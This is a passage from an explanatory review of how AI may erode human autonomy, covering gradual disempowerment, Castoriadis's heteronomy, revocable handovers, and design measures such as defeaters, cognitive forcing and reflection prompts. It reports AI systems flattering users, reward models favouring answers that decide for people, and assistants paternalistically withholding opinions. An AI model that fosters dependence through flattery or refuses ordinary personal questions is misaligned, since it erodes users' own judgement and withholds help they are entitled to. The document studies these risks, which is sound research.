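It is unclear how far institutions depend on this pressure. Some states that live on oil revenue give their citizens little say, which fits the argument. But Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. Many countries also look after pensioners whose labour they don't need. But pensioners vote and have children who work, so their treatment is only weak evidence of what would happen if hardly anybody's labour was needed.

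### Whether any benefit could make up for the loss

Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions could stop serving people, but Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people would lose something irreplaceable even if AI served them perfectly. In Krook's scenario, AI is far more intelligent than humans and acts in their best interests. People would get worse results whenever they decided for themselves, so they would decide less and less, and institutions would come to resist human decisions. Krook compares this to putting the entire human race under a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to run an adult's affairs.

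Krook holds that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy, and uses the example of the "happy slave" to defend this view. Defenders of American slavery claimed that enslaved people were content and had food and shelter, so their lack of freedom did them no harm. In response, Krook cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

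Douglass's testimony shows that enslaved people who seemed happy were not. That refutes the slaveholders, but it doesn't establish Krook's claim that no benefit could compensate for lost autonomy. For that, Krook needs a case in which the benefit is real and the loss still outweighs it. Slavery also involved violence and owners who served their own interests, so we can't infer from our horror at it how bad it would be to live under a kind and competent guardian. Many people would still refuse such a life, but that is a value judgement others may not share.

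The claim is also much less plausible for small losses. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Giving up driving for that much safety may well be worthwhile. Krook worries about the next step, when the car won't take its owner to a friend's birthday party because it is raining.

The claim that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy conflicts with the prediction that people will hand over their decisions because it would be illogical not to. If the claim is true, handing them over would be illogical. The argument from accumulation can resolve this conflict, since each handover might be worth making even if all of them together aren't.

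The philosopher Warren Quinn described a puzzle with this structure in 1990. A man wears a device that causes pain. Each week he can turn it up one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so it always seems sensible to take the money. Eventually he is in agony and would gladly give back all the money to return to the start. He could avoid this by choosing a stopping point in advance and keeping to it. That is harder for a society, because if one bank stops, the other thirty-nine can still continue.

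### What collective heteronomy would be

A society might also fail to stop because it no longer believes it can change its rules. In *The Imaginary Institution of Society* (1975), the Greek-French philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis argued that every society creates its own laws, customs and values, but most credit them to something beyond themselves, such as a god, the ancestors, nature or the laws of history. He called these societies heteronomous. In an autonomous society, people know they made the rules and can therefore ask whether the rules are good. He took ancient Athens as an early, partial example of autonomy. Its decrees opened with the statement that the council and the people had thought them good.

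Castoriadis would disagree with Chin and colleagues about religious societies. They say humanity has largely been in control throughout history, even though people believed that many of their goals came from a divine order. This fits their definition of control, since people set goals and achieved them. For Castoriadis, the same people lived heteronomously, because they couldn't question rules they believed God had made.

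His idea applies to the forty banks. Somebody chose to have the lending systems predict defaults, and could have had them give weight to what a loan would do for a struggling town. Suppose that after a generation everyone, from refused applicants to the finance minister, treats a credit score as simply a fact about a person. They might argue about whether a score is accurate, but they would never think to ask what lending is for. The country would then be collectively heteronomous in this area, even if parliament could change the systems with a single vote.

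Conversely, people could lose control without becoming heteronomous in Castoriadis's sense. They might know who designed the systems and resent the systems, yet be unable to change them. They would still know what control they wanted back.

People could come to credit their rules to a machine, even one they know humans built. Few people would go as far as Way of the Future, which Chin and colleagues mention, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that worships a godhead based on AI. But nobody writes out the rules that a machine-learning system follows, so "the model decided" sounds truer than "the bank decided", although people at the bank chose the data and the objective. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* notes that collective self-governance requires people to understand why decisions are made, which is difficult if even the bank can't explain a score.

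### Can a society take decisions back?

Companies sometimes reverse a handover because it goes badly. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it cut back on hiring. Chin and colleagues report that service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and that Klarna's chief executive admitted the company had gone too far and promised to hire people again. Competition can undo dependence when customers notice that the machine is worse. It encourages dependence when the machine is cheaper and as good, and Krook's argument is about machines that are better. Klarna could also find people who knew how to do the job, which would have been harder if every company had made the same change twenty years earlier.

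Laws can limit handovers even when the machines perform well. The ozone layer is an encouraging precedent, which Chin and colleagues mention in passing. As in the argument from accumulation, each spray can did almost no damage and nobody decided on the total. But scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the gases responsible, and the layer has been recovering. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made the most important banks hold more capital, and they left the highest category of importance empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. Chin and colleagues suggest similar obligations for AI companies that become too important to fail.

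So the third premise describes a situation that governments can change. But using spray cans didn't make governments worse at deliberating. If officials rely on AI to identify problems and judge which laws are feasible, the handovers may weaken the institutions that would have to reverse them. If a machine is designed only to get the best decision, waiting for people would also improve its decisions less as their skills decline, which could speed up the process.

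Another objection is that societies have never decided most things deliberately. Nobody chooses the price of bread or the layout of an old city, and voters leave interest rates to central bankers whose models they couldn't follow. If unplanned outcomes and trust in experts destroyed self-determination, no modern country would have any. The first three premises are also true of markets, so they aren't enough to show that many small handovers cost a society its self-determination.

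AI might still be different. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that a few companies and models may take over decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but they may be unable to remove an AI system or find out why it acted. These differences depend on how countries govern AI. A public system with published reasons and an elected overseer could be more accountable than some central banks. Castoriadis might add that the comparison with markets isn't very reassuring, since people often talk about "what the market demands" as if nobody had made its rules either.

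The ozone precedent also depended on measurement, and nobody has measured the threshold in the fourth premise. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts put the chance that centralised power leads to a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10%, even if people take practical steps to prevent it. But "catastrophic" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as the global collapse of democracy, so this isn't an estimate of how likely societies are to lose their self-determination. Saeri and colleagues also say their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

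Moon and Boudreaux recommend a more direct check, in which organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. Just as the hospital could sort letters without AI for a day each month, the forty banks could try lending without their systems for a week each year. If they managed it slowly and at some expense, they would be dependent on the systems but able to stop using them. If most of them couldn't do it at all, the country would learn that it was much closer to the threshold than it appeared from its laws.

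## How can AI be designed to leave people in charge of their own judgement?

If none of a bank's loan officers could still judge an applicant, a week of lending without AI would go badly. The bank would then be discovering a loss of skill that the AI's designers might have prevented.

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) suggest how to protect the autonomy of people who make decisions with AI advice, such as doctors and judges. They focus on autonomy within one field of skill. This autonomy consists of competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and authenticity, which means that the values behind those judgements are the person's own. Like Danaher, they accept that losing a skill can be harmless, and they worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

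### When advice gives no sign of its errors

AI advice usually comes without signs that it's wrong. By contrast, somebody who picks up a broken shovel can see and feel that it's broken. An MRI scanner is far more complicated, but radiologists learn how it fails, and they pause the scan if a patient breathes at the wrong moment because they know the image will be inaccurate. An image classifier that relies too much on colour may label another bright yellow object a banana, and the label looks the same as a correct one. The classifier's confidence score may not help either, because a tiny change to an image can produce a badly wrong answer with high confidence.

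Buijsman and colleagues argue that this damages competence even before anyone has lost a skill. To use a tool well, people have to notice when to stop and think, which requires a sense of doubt that responds to real problems. If wrong advice seems as sound as right advice, they will trust the system too much or too little.

Common techniques for explaining an AI's outputs didn't help people reject wrong ones in the studies cited by Buijsman and colleagues. They suggest giving people "defeaters" instead, which are facts that count against a particular output. For example, the hospital's triage system could warn the consultant that a letter is unlike any it was trained on. Similarly, NarxCare uses a patient's history of medication purchases to estimate whether they are addicted to opioids. Some of those purchases may be painkillers for a pet, so a second program could point out prescriptions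 from vets. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for such warnings is still lacking. A warning about unusual letters would also miss any mistakes the system makes on ordinary ones.

People must also be free to act on their doubts. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises may be labelled overprescribers and could lose their licences, so a warning that the system may be wrong won't help them much.

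A more thorough solution is to stop asking people to correct an AI that does the same task as they do. In one study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI system instead examined each patient's images independently, and the patient had further tests if either suspected cancer. This detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists and took less work, and the radiologist still read images unaided.

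This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the warnings, although the study measured detection and didn't test whether the radiologists kept their skills. The arrangement also suits screening particularly well because further tests can settle disagreements. If the loan officer and the lending system disagree about an applicant, there may be no further test, so somebody has to decide which judgement to follow.

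### When advice changes what people value

Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI that favoured one side. They tended to adopt its view, both in what they wrote and in the opinions they gave the researchers afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't.

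People's values change, often for good reasons. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change can be authentic only if the person could become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. A hiring manager who has used a CV filter for years might come to distrust anybody with a gap in their employment without knowing where she got the idea. This may be harder to repair than a lost skill, because removing the filter doesn't restore her old standards. But there is little evidence that such changes last. In a study of medical images, people who had used a biased AI continued to make more errors without it, but only in a task that followed soon afterwards.

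Buijsman and colleagues propose two remedies. One is "positive friction", deliberately interrupting people so that they reflect on what they are doing. The other is adapting the system to each user's values, so that users don't drift towards the mostly Western values of current models.

Adapting to the user could create another problem, because an assistant that always sees things her way might protect her values while making her more willing to let it decide. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed three weeks of messages from 1,015 people whose chatbot affirmed them, challenged them or did neither. They measured how often people used the chatbot as an "oracle", meaning that they asked it to settle a subjective personal question for them. People did this in 5.4% of messages with the affirming chatbot, 5.5% with the challenging one and 4.4% with the one that did neither.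 These differences are small, and sharing someone's values isn't the same as flattering them.

### What a personal assistant would have to do

An adviser leaves the final decision to the user, but a personal assistant may book the flight or negotiate the contract itself. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, turn the four design properties of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues into requirements for such assistants:

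- The user knows what the assistant should and should not do.
- The user can understand what it is doing and ask about it.
- The user, or somebody else, can observe its decisions and intervene.
- The assistant tells the user where its actions are leading and what the consequences will be.

Meeting these requirements depends on choices that nobody has yet made. Suppose an assistant negotiates a job for its user. If it is greedy, it may accept a job that pays well but has no future, and if everybody's assistant is greedy, some people will end up much worse off. If it also considers other people's interests, the user may get less and can more easily deny responsibility for the result by saying it served the greater good.

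The assistant must also pursue either what the user wants now or what she would want if she were better informed. Pursuing what she would want if better informed might serve her better, but she would find it harder to tell a clever choice from a mistake, and she might accept a bad outcome because she assumes the assistant knows best. An assistant could also give weight to what other people want, and never offer her a flight because most of them object to flying. Kuilman and colleagues point out that such an assistant might be under meaningful human control without being under the user's control.

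Closer supervision would help, but people want an assistant so they don't have to supervise everything. Kuilman and colleagues refer to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's control paradox, in which people give up direct control to get better results and risk losing control altogether.

They leave open whether people can have meaningful control over personal assistants, because the idea of a personal assistant is still too vague to yield definite requirements, and because users differ in how well they can understand an assistant and intervene. These are good reasons to doubt promises about an assistant that does everything. Vagueness is less of a problem for a narrow assistant, since a company can state exactly what it is allowed to do, such as book train tickets for under €200.

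### Asking for the person's judgement first

A system can ask for the user's view before it shows its own. Sterz and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether this prevents errors, but it does make reliance measurable. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that agreement with an AI doesn't by itself show reliance, because the person may already have held the same view. If the user's first answer is recorded, researchers can count how often she switches to the AI's answer or measure how far she moves towards it. For example, if the loan officer puts the risk of default at 10%, the system estimates 20% and she settles on 15%, she has given its advice a weight of one half. This works only if she takes her first answer seriously and doesn't just type a number to see the system's estimate.

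Designers can also require people to answer a question before accepting an AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two such questions on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks. The drafts for three tasks contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, a second had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth had no questions.

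People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no questions. The experiment therefore suggests that looking for assumptions is better than answering the what-if question, but it doesn't establish that either is better than having no question at all.

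In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of a correct assessment were instead 55% lower with the assumptions question than with no question. But this analysis also reverses which tasks people found harder, so it may contain a coding error. If it does, the question may have helped.

According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), questions that prompt people to reason about an AI's answer can help them spot flawed claims, whereas explanations can make them rely on it more.

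### Showing the options that the system left out

Many personal questions have no correct answer to check against. When Maria asks whether to take the job in another city, an assistant could describe several ways to approach the choice and what might follow from each, without recommending one. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) says AI systems should show users alternatives and support their reasoning instead of supplying conclusions, but this is only a proposal.

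Cheng and colleagues tested whether models can be made to answer this way. Models consistently settled the question for the user less often when told that the user wanted to work it out themselves. Additional training had about the same effect on four smaller models. When the models had to guess what the user wanted, three commercial models assumed the user wanted a fast answer in 49–58% of cases, and the smaller models did so in at most 8%.

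Two hundred people then compared ordinary answers with answers from the retrained models. They preferred the ordinary answers overall, but chose the retrained models' answers when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. Nobody has yet shown that people who receive answers like these for months defer less to AI or make choices they are happier with.

A list of options can also steer the person who reads it. If the assistant doesn't mention that Maria could ask her current employer for a raise, she may not think of it. She could protect herself by writing her own list first, which would also show her what the assistant left out.

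### Prompting people to reflect

*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes that a person and an AI system reflect on values together. Its main example is a negotiator who wants to be fair. A fair outcome might match what each side put in (equity), be the same for both (equality) or favour whoever needs it more.

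Suppose a woman and her brother sell a flat for €90,000, and she paid two-thirds of the original price. She would get €60,000 under equity (shares based on contribution), €45,000 under equality (equal shares), and perhaps less under need if her brother is in debt. A support system could show her all three results, along with a reminder that she argued for equal shares last year, when her brother had contributed more. She would still make the decision herself, whether she has a good explanation or has found what Jonker and colleagues call a moral blind spot.

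Jonker and colleagues haven't tested this with users. They warn that reflection can overload people, and that people may not be motivated to reflect if they rarely have to.

Cheng and colleagues tried a different kind of prompt, which showed people how they had been using AI. A program analysed the chat histories of 52 people and gave each a report. Before seeing it, only 12 correctly named their most common way of using AI for personal questions. Afterwards, 19 said they intended to rely on AI less as an oracle. One person asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

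It isn't known whether any of the participants changed their habits. The study had no comparison group, and the people who downloaded and shared their chat histories may have been unusually interested in them. Not everyone saw a problem, since 25 said they used AI about as much as they wanted to.

### Practising without the system and planning for its end

Like Bainbridge, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the machine, at least for high-risk tasks. We don't ask accountants to practise long division, because calculators hardly ever fail and serious failures are easy to notice, but neither is true of current AI. Buijsman and colleagues know of no evidence on whether such practice would help people cope with AI that gives no sign of its errors.

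Schools have to decide which skills students should practise. Balzan, Angeli and colleagues, in *Tools or crutches?*, propose that teachers treat autonomy as a budget to divide between students and machines. For instance, a teacher might have students construct an argument themselves and let AI correct the grammar. This gives teachers a way to plan, but it hasn't been tested in a classroom and doesn't specify how much independent work is enough.

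Planning for the system's withdrawal has received less attention. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) includes an end-of-life phase in its framework for robots that adapt to individual users. Suppose a robot reminds an elderly man to take his pills, and the manufacturer plans to stop supporting it. He would be safer if he had already practised with a written chart, or if his daughter knew his routine. The hospital needs a similar plan to keep its handover revocable. Planning for withdrawal is also a proposal, but the case for it depends little on experiments because products do get discontinued.

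### What the extra effort costs

Even a short prompt takes a lot of time if people see it often. If the hospital's consultants spent one extra minute on each of 300 letters, they would lose five hours a day. The hospital could show the prompt only for doubtful letters, but then it would rely on the system to identify them.

Independent judgement can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the triage system correctly classifies 95% of letters as urgent or not urgent, a consultant working alone correctly classifies 85%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree about 185 letters in every 1,000, and the system is right about more than three-quarters of those. If a prompt just makes her confident enough to overrule the system whenever they disagree, accuracy will fall from 95% to 85%. If it helps her recognise the 40 or so letters that she got right and the system got wrong, accuracy could rise to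 99%. A prompt should therefore help people tell good advice from bad, because making them more sceptical in general may do harm.

People may also dislike the measures that work. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Buçinca and colleagues that the prompts that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. In Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment, people rated the what-if question as more helpful, even though those who answered it accepted the most faulty work.

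### Who decides when people should think for themselves?

An assistant that withholds its recommendation so that Maria will think harder has decided on her behalf what is good for her. In *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, Alfrink (2025) follows Prunkl in counting paternalistic interventions among AI's threats to autonomy, so a measure meant to protect autonomy could undermine it.

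Xu and colleagues show why it isn't enough to ask users whether they are happy. Someone under pressure from a violent partner may state her decision firmly, and someone who has gradually handed over her judgement may be satisfied. Xu and colleagues conclude that "surface consent is therefore not evidence of autonomy". That seems too strong. Consent can mislead, but if it counted for nothing, a system could override anybody and treat their objections as a symptom. They see a similar danger in labelling people as vulnerable, because the label can justify ignoring what those people say they need. They propose that the system assess the situation instead of the person, and that each assessment expire. This limits how long an intervention lasts, but the system still decides when to intervene.

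Some measures are more open to the charge of paternalism than others. A hospital that makes its consultants record their own view first is protecting patients, as it does when it makes them wash their hands. A warning that a letter is unusual gives consultants information without restricting their choices. The objection is strongest when an adult asks about her own life and the assistant refuses to give an opinion.

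In that case, the user could decide in advance. Maria could tell her assistant to ask for her view before answering questions about work and family, and to answer everything else directly. She should be able to override this at any time, though she may be most likely to do so when she least wants to think. One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study said they let AI decide when they were under stress and preferred to work things out themselves when life was normal.

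Many people won't change the settings. Andriella and colleagues note that choosing them takes effort and disadvantages people with less time or technical confidence. Somebody therefore has to choose a default, and no single default will suit everybody. When Cheng and colleagues asked 52 participants how an AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help with thinking, and 6 leaned towards direction.

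### How a loss of autonomy can look like success

The loan officer's bank could not tell from her speed and override rate whether the system had become perfect or she had stopped reading the files. Suppose she used to decide six files an hour and overruled the system in one case out of ten. Now that she confirms results in batches, she gets through a hundred an hour and overrules none. The bank would probably be pleased with her output and take the lack of disagreement as a sign that the system had become more accurate.

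Measures of engagement can mislead in a similar way. An assistant's maker will see Maria as a loyal customer if she consults it before every decision, but as a customer it is losing if the assistant helps her become more confident in her own judgement and she needs it less.

User ratings can make the problem worse when companies use them to train models. Cheng and colleagues scored their models' answers with a reward model, a program that estimates how good an answer is and can be used in training. The models that settled personal questions least often got the lowest scores, partly because they asked more clarifying questions, which seem less helpful at the time. Training a model to raise that score would tend to make it decide more for its users. In the three-week study, the affirming chatbot made people feel most understood, and they increasingly used it as an oracle. Sharma and colleagues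 found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them.

A better measure would count how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice. The bank could test the loan officer with planted errors, as the hospital could test its overseer. Maria's assistant is harder to assess, because there is no known right answer to where she should live. Its maker could ask her a year later whether she still endorses the decision and can give her own reasons for it, though this would take far more work than counting how often she logs in.
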